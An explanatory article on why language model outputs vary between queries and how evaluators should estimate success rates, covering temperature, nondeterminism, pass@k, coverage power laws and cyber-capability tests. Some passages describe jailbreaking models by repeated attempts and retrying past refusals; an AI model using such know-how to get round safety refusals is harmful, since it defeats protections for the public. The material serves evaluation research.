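# Random variation in language model outputs: repeated queries, temperature and the risk of underestimating what a model can do

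## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

A large language model generates text one piece at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who send the same question to the same model can therefore get different wording, different reasoning and sometimes different conclusions. This hardly matters in casual use, but it matters a good deal to someone testing what a model can do, such as whether it can find a security hole in a program or the false step in a proof, because each query produces only one of many possible answers. A model that misses the hole on the first attempt may find it on the tenth, and an evaluator who stopped after the first would wrongly record that the model can't find it.

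A query, or run, is one independent attempt by a model at a task from a fresh start. Many models now work as agents, which read files, run commands and look at the results before deciding on the next step. For an agent, the whole sequence of steps counts as one query.

### From scores to a choice

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits, and a higher logit means a more likely continuation. A formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it in the form that includes the temperature, T:

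p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is the probability of drawing token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At T = 0.5, the gaps between scores double before the exponential is taken, and the probabilities become about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At T = 0.2, the first token has a probability of over 99 percent. The order of the tokens never changes, but the third token is drawn about once in 11 times at T = 1, once in 63 at T = 0.5 and once in 22,000 at T = 0.2. Lowering the temperature proportionally reduces the least likely tokens the most, so it can remove findings that a model reaches only through an improbable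 token.

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The greedy answer can be less probable than another complete answer, so it should not be regarded as the model's real answer, with the others as noise around it. Suppose a bug report can open with "The loop" (60 percent) or "The lock" (40 percent). After "The loop" the text can continue in ten equally likely ways, while after "The lock" one continuation has a probability of 90 percent. Each complete report about the loop then has a probability of 6 percent, and the most likely report about the lock has a probability of 36 percent. Greedy decoding never produces that lock report, because it selects "The loop" before generating the rest of the text.

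Another setting, top-p, excludes the least probable tokens. The software ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, and draws only from that set. With a threshold of 0.9 in the three-token example at T = 1, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 91 percent, so the software excludes the third, and the probabilities of the first two rise to 73 and 27 percent. Top-k is cruder and keeps a fixed number of tokens. Top-p is also called nucleus sampling, which *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) credits to a 2020 paper by Ari Holtzman and colleagues.

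### How one token changes the rest

Each token drawn becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next scores, so one different token can change the rest of the answer. If the most probable token has a 99.9 percent chance of being drawn at each step, the chance of drawing it every time in a 1,000-token answer is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 percent. Over 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the chance is under one in 20,000.

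Most of these differences are harmless, such as a synonym or a comma, but a few determine the outcome. A proof that opens with "Suppose the contrary" and one that opens with "We use induction on n" diverge within a few tokens, and the model rarely goes back to try the other opening.

An agent's runs can vary even more, because its early choices determine what it gets to read. For example, an agent looking for a bug in a program's networking code might open the file-parsing code first in 90 percent of runs and spend all its effort there. If it opens the networking code in the other 10 percent and recognises the bug in four out of five of those, it succeeds in 8 percent of runs overall. Someone who watched a single run would probably see the agent search the wrong files and conclude that it could not recognise this kind of bug, when it usually does if it reads the code containing it.

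### Why temperature zero still varies

Models that companies host for many users often give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which uses no random sampling and so should give the same answer every time. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic".

Atil and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B). They ran each set ten times per model, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number from which a random number generator starts). On some sets, the best of the ten runs scored 5 to 15 percentage points above the worst. Longer answers varied more, as expected if each extra token is another chance to diverge. Blackwell and colleagues asked six models of the same period about compass directions,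 repeating most of the tests 30 times. No combination of temperature and seed made all six models repeat their answers exactly.

Small Llama 3 models were an exception in both studies. Blackwell and colleagues ran one on a Mac and got identical answers whenever they fixed the seed, and Atil and colleagues got identical answers from one on their own graphics processors (GPUs). This suggested that the variation came from how companies serve models rather than from the models themselves. Atil and colleagues suspected the techniques that let a server handle many requests at once, though they could only speculate about machines they did not control.

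In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and part of it is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A short program in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. A model computes its logits through many such sums.

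Rounding explains why adding numbers in a different order gives a different result, but not why the order would differ between two identical requests. For the computation that turns a prompt into logits, Thinking Machines Lab rejected the usual explanation that a GPU's many cores work in parallel and their results are added in the order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result every time, to the last bit.

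A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together in a batch, and the size of that batch changes with traffic. The GPU's programs divide up long sums differently for small and large batches, to keep all the cores busy. The order of addition and the last digits of the logits therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. No text passes from one user's request to another's, but users can't control the load on the server, so its effects look random to them. A model that runs on a private machine, one request at a time, doesn't have this problem, which fits what the two earlier groups saw.

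These rounding differences are tiny and change a greedy choice only where the two leading tokens are nearly tied, but a single near tie can make two answers diverge. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters), to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further splits followed.

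The lab then rewrote the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. In one step of the computation, for example, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 of them, ordinary software might split the sum into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts the next. The rewritten version always uses parts of 256, which gives three full parts and a remainder of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test load that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving open models, built on this work later the same month.

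Getting exactly the same answer again still depends on using the same machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can also change the answers, most of all with reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. The choice of supplier may matter too. Blackwell and colleagues put the same 100 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3 percent through Microsoft and 84.0 percent through OpenAI, a small but statistically significant gap.

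Variation at temperature zero arises only when the top tokens are nearly tied, so it shouldn't be treated as a sample of what a model might say. A token with a 24 percent probability against the top token's 67 percent, like the second token in the example above, is never chosen under greedy decoding, however busy the server is.

### Which models still accept a temperature

Users can no longer set the temperature on most leading commercial models. This change took a little over a year.

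OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, already accepted only the default temperature of 1. In a post on the company's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, a user reproduced the error returned when a program requested a temperature of 0.2. The next generation is almost as strict. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, requires developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that level, so developers cannot change the temperature on either model. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, so developers can change the temperature on those models if they turn reasoning off.

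Anthropic has restricted sampling settings in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, it let developers set temperature or top-p but not both. With Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, a request that set either one failed with an error, as Kim warned other developers in *Claude Opus 4.7*. The restriction remained as of 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* told developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and added that some values return an error. LiteLLM, whose software relays requests to many companies' models, specifies that any value other than the default returns an error for the preceding model, Fable 5.1.

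Google's Gemini API changelog lists all three settings as deprecated from 21 July 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* say custom values "will be ignored if set" on two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. As of 25 October, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete the settings. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, after the deprecation.

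For an evaluator, a model that ignores the temperature setting is worse than one that rejects it, because an error stops the test while a model that ignores the setting answers as usual. In a blog post about Gemini 3.6 Flash, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that such a request stays valid, but the developer loses the control the setting was supposed to provide. An evaluator could easily publish results "at temperature zero" that the model produced at its default temperature.

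Open-weight models are the main exception. EmpirioLabs, a hosting company, still offers Google's open Gemma 4 with any temperature from 0 to 2, and people who run such a model on their own hardware control every part of the sampling. Evaluators of closed frontier models usually have to accept the randomness the developer has set, and can learn about it only by repeating the query.

### Success probability

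Repeating a query helps estimate the model's success probability, p, which is the share of queries that would succeed if someone gave the same model the same task, with the same settings, indefinitely. Nobody can observe p directly, but three successes in ten queries suggest a value somewhere around 30 percent. A single query gives only one success or failure, and a model whose p is 10 percent should be expected to fail nine times in ten.

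That definition includes the words "with the same settings" because p depends on the settings. On a perfectly repeatable system at temperature zero, every query gives the same answer, so p for any task is either 0 or 1. The same model at temperature 1 may have a p of 0.3 on the same task. Each figure describes the model under one set of conditions, and neither is the one true value. Changing the model's tools or instructions can also change p.

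A single score can hide how much a model's answers vary between runs. Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on 100 college mathematics questions at temperature zero, and its median score was 69 percent. It answered 44 questions correctly in all ten runs and 12 in none. It got the other 44 right on some runs and wrong on others, so for nearly half the test there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the model can answer the question.

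A model's capability is better described by how often each outcome occurs than by the result of one attempt. A single failure cannot distinguish a model that always fails a task from one that succeeds on one query in twenty. The difference matters in practice because a person who can check the answers and keep asking will eventually get a correct one from the second model.

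## How does the chance of success grow with the number of queries?

The easiest way to find the chance that at least one of several queries succeeds is to start from the chance that they all fail. If a model's success probability on a task is p, one query fails with probability 1 − p. Two independent queries both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k queries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

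pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The agent that finds a networking bug in 8 percent of its runs has a 34 percent chance of finding it at least once in five runs and a 57 percent chance in ten. Each further run adds less than the one before it, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. The first run adds 8 percentage points and the tenth adds 3.8. If p is the chance of success in one run, the first success takes 1/p runs on average, which is 12.5 for this agent, but an evaluator who wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success needs 36.

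| Success probability (p) | Chance of success in 10 queries | Chance of success in 100 queries | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 8% | 57% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

When p is small, the last column is close to 3/p, so a task with a tenth of the success probability needs about ten times as many queries. Pass@k counts a success if any of the k answers is correct, even if no one could tell which one.

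### What independence means

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the queries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. Independent queries can still share a weakness, such as a kind of bug the model never recognises. All ten queries will then miss the bug, and the formula covers this case because p is zero.

Queries are not independent when something links their results. Suppose an evaluator sends the same prompt ten times with the same random seed, and the system always returns the same output for the same prompt and seed. All ten outputs will be identical, so the chance of finding the bug stays at 8 percent. A retry in the same conversation is not independent either, because the model's input now includes its failed attempt. The retry might be more likely to succeed than the first try, or it might repeat the same mistake.

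Dependence between queries can also help. If someone could arrange ten queries so that no two ever succeeded together, while each kept its 8 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 80 percent, against 57 percent for independent queries. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that without changing the odds of any single query, no arrangement of k queries can raise this chance by more than (1 − 1/k)^k above that of independent queries. For ten queries, the limit is about 35 percentage points. The gain is largest at p = 10 percent, where the best arrangement raises the chance of at least one success from 65 to 100 percent. A larger gain requires changing the odds of individual queries, for instance with a different prompt.

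### When every query fails

Evaluators rarely know p, so they have to estimate it from results. Ten failures in a row are weaker evidence that an agent can't do a task than they seem, because an agent with a p of 8 percent would fail all ten attempts 43 percent of the time.

The usual way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value at which the observed result would have only a 5 percent chance. For ten failures, solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a particular side effect. At 95 percent confidence, then, a model that fails ten times might still succeed on one query in four. The 95 percent confidence means that an evaluator who always sets limits this way will set them too low at most 5 percent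 of the time. It is not the probability that this model's p is below 26 percent, which also depends on how plausible different values of p were before the test.

The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n after n failures. It works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The rule gives 30 percent at n = 10, where the exact limit is 26 percent, and 3 percent at n = 100, where the exact limit is 2.95 percent.

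A hundred failures therefore limit p to about 3 percent, and a thousand limit it to about 0.3 percent. No number of failures brings the limit to zero. The calculation also assumes that the failures are real, but a faulty test that rejects correct answers would also produce a score of zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports finding none, and the same question applies to a model's score of zero.

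### Estimating pass@k from a set of queries

Suppose 3 of 10 queries succeed and the evaluator wants to know pass@5. One option is to split the ten into two groups of five and see how many groups contain a success, but the answer then depends on how the successes happen to fall. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, avoid this by considering every possible group. With n queries and c successes, there are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the queries, and C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures. Their estimate is

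pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, of which 21 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. If fewer than k queries failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

Putting the observed success rate of 3/10 into the simple formula instead gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that this method gives estimates that are too low on average. They point out that it amounts to drawing five queries from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once. They prove that their own estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if someone repeated the whole experiment many times.

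If p is 0.3, the true value of pass@5 is 0.832. But ten queries don't always produce three successes. Two successes would give a simple estimate of 0.672, which is 0.16 too low, while four would give 0.922, which is only 0.09 too high. These errors don't cancel out, so the simple estimate averages 0.760 over all possible results, while the estimate from groups averages 0.832.

An estimate that is right on average can still be inaccurate in any one experiment. The group method gives 0.778 for two successes in ten and 0.976 for four, so chance can change the estimate a lot when there are only ten queries. Chen and colleagues made 200 queries per task to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. The method can't estimate pass@k when k is larger than the number of queries, because ten queries can't contain a group of 20.

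The evaluator also has to fix n in advance. Someone who keeps querying until the first success, then estimates p as one divided by the number of queries, tends to overestimate it. If the true p is 8 percent, the estimate averages 22 percent, mainly because a success on the first query counts as 100 percent.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A benchmark contains many tasks, each with its own p, and the average p is a poor predictor of how many tasks a model will solve with repeated queries. Suppose p is 0 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the other half. With ten queries per task, the model solves almost every task in the second half and none in the first, so coverage is about 50 percent. The formula predicts 94 percent if we use the average p of 0.25.

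Success probabilities vary this much across real tasks. Chen and colleagues show three problems from HumanEval, their set of 164 short programming tasks, on which one version of Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If each problem had the average probability, 0.36, the chance of solving it at least once in ten queries would be 99 percent. Using each problem's own probability gives chances of nearly 100, 84 and 5 percent, which average 63 percent.

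A prediction of coverage based on the average p is never too low. An easy task that the model solves in nine of ten queries adds no more to coverage than if the model had solved it once, but all nine successes raise the average p. Evaluators should therefore estimate pass@k for each task and average the estimates to get the expected coverage.

The same effect changes the shape of the curve as k grows. On a single task with p = 0.5, each query halves the chance that the model has not yet succeeded, so ten queries reduce it to about one in a thousand. Across a large set of tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k queries is 1/(k + 1). Reducing that share to a tenth takes 9 queries, to a hundredth 99, and to a thousandth 999. This is roughly a power law, in which multiplying the number of queries by ten always divides the unsolved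 share by the same factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain why power laws like this had turned up in experiments with repeated queries. Earlier researchers had put 128 competition mathematics problems to Pythia, a family of small open models, 10,000 times each. Others had tried thousands of times to jailbreak commercial models, that is, to get them to answer harmful requests they are trained to refuse. In both cases the negative logarithm of coverage fell approximately as

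−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model and set of tasks. Once most tasks are solved, the left-hand side is nearly the same as the unsolved share. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the tasks one by one, each followed the formula for a single p and fell exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average.

This is because after k queries, nearly all tasks with p well above 1/k are solved, and most tasks with p well below 1/k are not. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many tasks have p smaller than roughly 1/k. If that number shrinks as a power of 1/k, coverage follows a power law with the same exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse. If coverage follows a power law with exponent b, the density of tasks near p = 0 must be proportional to p^(b − 1).

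A small b means that many tasks are very hard for the model and that coverage rises slowly with more queries. For the smallest Pythia model, b was 0.194, so halving −log(coverage) took about 36 times as many queries. For the largest, b was 0.370, so it took 6.5 times as many.

Llama 3 8B was the one exception to the pattern. Repeated attempts jailbroke it on every request in the set, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law. The explanation predicts this faster fall when, as here, there is no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the average decline. The jailbreaking data are slightly less clean than the mathematics data, because the researchers who collected them stopped at the first success and ran their attempts in batches of 60. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "independent attempts" not quite the right term, but they expect only a small effect on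 their results.

### Predicting beyond the queries made

If coverage follows a regular curve, an evaluator might be able to predict the result of 1,000 queries per task from only 50. The most common method is to plot −log(coverage) against the number of queries, k, on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line to the measured points and extend it.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same queries, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the rest. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other ten have a probability of one in 10,000. On average, 55 tasks remain unsolved after one query and 19 after nine. A line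 through those two points predicts that 2 will remain after 999 queries, but 9 will. The early decline comes almost entirely from the other 90 tasks, so the line doesn't reflect how rarely the ten hard ones are solved.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies across the tasks. They assume p follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting curve. With α = 1 and β = 9, for example, the average p is 10 percent and the share of tasks still unsolved after k queries is 9/(9 + k). The model would therefore solve 53 percent of the tasks within 10 queries and 92 percent within 100. If every task had a p of exactly 10 percent, it would solve 65 percent and over 99.9 percent.

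They also spend their queries unevenly. Each new query goes to the task with the fewest successes so far or, if several tasks tie, to the one with the fewest attempts. Hard tasks therefore get more queries than easy ones. It takes many queries to tell whether a task's p is one in 500 or one in 50,000, and the difference has a large effect on coverage at 1,000 queries. The difference between a p of 0.25 and 0.75 has no effect, because the model will solve the task either way.

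To test the method, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, fewer than 100 per task on average, to predict coverage at up to 1,000 queries. The straight-line method often predicted coverage above 100 percent. An earlier method based on Schaeffer and colleagues' work, which also fits a distribution but sorts the tasks into bins first, consistently predicted coverage that was too low for large numbers of queries. The new method was the most accurate across the models and data sets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods.

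In a simulation with 64 invented tasks, predictions for 1,000 queries based on only four queries per task were typically off by 17 percentage points with the older distribution method and by 0.4 with the new fit. Sending more queries to the hard tasks cut these errors to about 5 and 0.2 points. However, the invented success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution (α = β = 1), so the new method's assumption about the tasks was exactly right. This may not hold for real benchmarks. Kazdan and colleagues note that even with unlimited queries, their method converges on the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not give the true coverage.

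The method handles tasks that the model can never solve especially badly, because a beta distribution contains no tasks with a p of exactly zero and so always predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100 percent. In another of their simulations, half the tasks had a p of 0.3 and half were impossible. When the queries were spread evenly, the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, and its predictions were too high. The predictions improved quickly when most of the queries went to the unsolved tasks.

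The tests used 10,000 attempts per task, which is too few to measure a p much below one in 10,000. The method's accuracy for rarer successes is therefore unknown. The method also requires independent queries with a fixed p, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their failed attempts.

### Rare behaviour in a model with many users

The developer of a widely used model has a similar problem on a larger scale. A test might contain a thousand prompts, while users send billions of requests a day. Each prompt has its own probability of producing some harmful output, and if users send n different prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful output is

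1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

A model can be almost certain to produce a harmful output across many prompts even if no single prompt is likely to elicit one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict this risk from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. They observed that the highest p in a set of prompts rises as the set grows, and that its negative logarithm follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the highest p is about one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Its negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest p will be about one in 460 among 10,000 prompts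 and one in 60 among 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

To check this, they had to measure very small probabilities, and querying a model millions of times per prompt would have cost too much. For most of the tests, they instead chose one specific harmful answer for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and computed its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low in 72 percent. They also used 1,000 prompts to forecast the overall chance of a harmful output for up to 500,000 prompts, and these forecasts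 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These forecasts are rough, but a developer who saw no harmful output in the test would otherwise have little evidence to forecast from. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues queried Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times on each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword, such as "bleach" in a recipe for chlorine gas. The forecasts were more accurate in this experiment, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5 for the highest p.

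The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. People trying to misuse a model adapt their prompts to what works, so real risk could grow faster than the forecast. The line is based on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can change it considerably.

### How many findings remain unseen?

In a search for bugs, unlike in a benchmark, nobody knows how many there are to find. Each run returns a list of findings, and the lists partly overlap. After several runs, an evaluator can use how often each finding has appeared to estimate how many new ones further runs would add. If nearly all of them appeared in several runs, few are probably left, but many findings that appeared only once suggest that further runs would turn up others.

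Ecologists do the same calculation when they survey several plots of land and want to know how many species they have missed. The statistician Anne Chao derived the estimate that they now call Chao2:

total ≈ S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

Here m is the number of runs, S is the number of distinct findings across all runs, Q1 is the number that appeared in exactly one run, and Q2 is the number that appeared in exactly two. Suppose ten runs produce 40 distinct findings, of which 12 appeared in one run and 6 in two. The estimated number of unseen findings is 0.9 × 144/12, or 10.8, which brings the total to about 51. The runs have therefore produced at most about four-fifths of what the model could find. Q1/m also gives a rough forecast of how many new findings the next run will add, in this case about 1.2.

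If every finding had the same p, the formula would give the exact number unseen, apart from chance variation in the counts. When some findings are harder than others, the true number is higher, which is why statisticians call Chao2 a lower bound. For example, a program might contain another hundred bugs, each of which the model notices in one run out of 10,000. Ten runs would probably reveal none of them, and the estimate would still be 51. Chao2's total also excludes bugs that the model can never recognise, so you can't use it to work out what share of all the real bugs a model has found.

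The formula also requires independent runs with the same settings, on a program that doesn't change between them. Duplicates must be matched correctly, because small mistakes have a large effect on the estimate. If three of the six findings that appeared twice were worded so differently that the evaluator counted each as two findings, there would seem to be 43 findings, 18 of them seen once and 3 seen twice, and the estimate would jump from 51 to 92. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If a model reports a different non-existent bug in every run, each one adds to Q1 and so raises the estimated number of real bugs still to be found.

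## How far can one query misstate what a model can do?

Querying a model once per task and averaging the results over many tasks gives a fair estimate of how often it succeeds, but a single query is a poor way to find out whether the model can do a particular task at all.

Suppose an evaluator runs each of a benchmark's 400 tasks once at the model's usual settings. A task with a 30 percent success probability adds 0.3 successes to the total on average, which is what it should contribute to pass@1. The overall score is therefore right on average, and because good luck on some tasks offsets bad luck on others, chance will rarely move it by more than 5 percentage points. This holds only if each query is a random draw at the settings the evaluator cares about. Under greedy decoding, the success probability on every task becomes 0 or 1, and the tasks that rise to 1 may not make up for those that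 fall to 0.

The list of tasks that the model solved is much less reliable than the average. If p were 10 percent on every task, one query per task would produce about 40 successes, and anyone who concluded that the model couldn't solve the other 360 tasks would be wrong about all of them. With 50 queries per task, the model would solve about 398 at least once. As long as the test of success is sound, the list can only understate what the model can do, because one success proves that the model can produce a correct result but one failure doesn't prove that it can't.

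### Ten attempts at a network attack

Evaluators are most tempted to stop after one or two attempts when each attempt is long and expensive, as in many tests of dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built one such test, The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look around to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

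At that rate, a single attempt would fail 70 percent of the time. Of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, 35 contain no success, so an evaluator who stopped at three would have had about a 29 percent chance of seeing none, and might have reported that no model could complete the attack. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. At 95 percent confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with any p from about 7 to 65 percent, so the chance that three attempts all fail could be anywhere from 81 percent down to 4 percent.

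An evaluator who saw only one failed attempt would also have underestimated how much the model had improved on its predecessors. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. From a typical failure, the evaluator would have recorded a small improvement and missed that the new model could take over the whole network.

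AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer checkpoint (a later version) of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. If we picked one of the newer checkpoint's ten attempts at random, it would be a failure 40 percent of the time. If we picked three, all of them would be failures about 3 percent of the time.

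The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the nine would split at least this unevenly by chance 37 percent of the time. Further evidence comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, which the earlier version never finished and the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

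The earlier version of the model failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the parts of the attack that involve ordinary computer systems. AISI therefore didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A model can score zero because of an obstacle that has little to do with the ability an evaluator wants to measure.

Attempts that are too short can also hide an ability. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators in the field typically allow. Allowing more tokens raised success rates and produced the first solutions to some tasks. AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks includes six that would take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of these every time. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

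Refusals vary between queries too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A few repeat attempts got past the refusals. An evaluator who counted one refusal as inability would have understated what the model could do for a user who asked again.

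A single attempt would have been enough on AISI's newest test, Zero Energy, a better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its chance of success per run above about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these figures don't apply to the public versions.

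The successful runs still varied a lot in time and cost. The five hours in the headline come from a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Even when one run is enough to show that a model can do a task, it can give readers the wrong idea of how quickly or cheaply the model does it.

### Small models with many attempts

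In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that coverage rises steeply with the number of attempts, especially for weaker models. They also found that once one attempt is correct, the hard part is identifying it. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary built on this in *Blind Spots* (2026) by asking how much of the gap between small and large models would remain after repeated attempts.

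One experiment compared Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, two models small enough to run on a consumer device, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training. Each model made 32 attempts at every task, working through a computer's command line, for example to configure a system or fix a program.

On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 had a pass@1 of 72.8 percent and Tmax-9B had 55.1 percent, a gap of 17.7 percentage points. With 32 attempts per task, they solved 92.0 and 84.0 percent of the tasks, which reduced the gap to 8.0 points. The gap narrowed less on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks. Tmax-9B solved 61.8 percent of those tasks with 32 attempts, nearly the same as the 62.3 percent GLM-5.2 solved with one.

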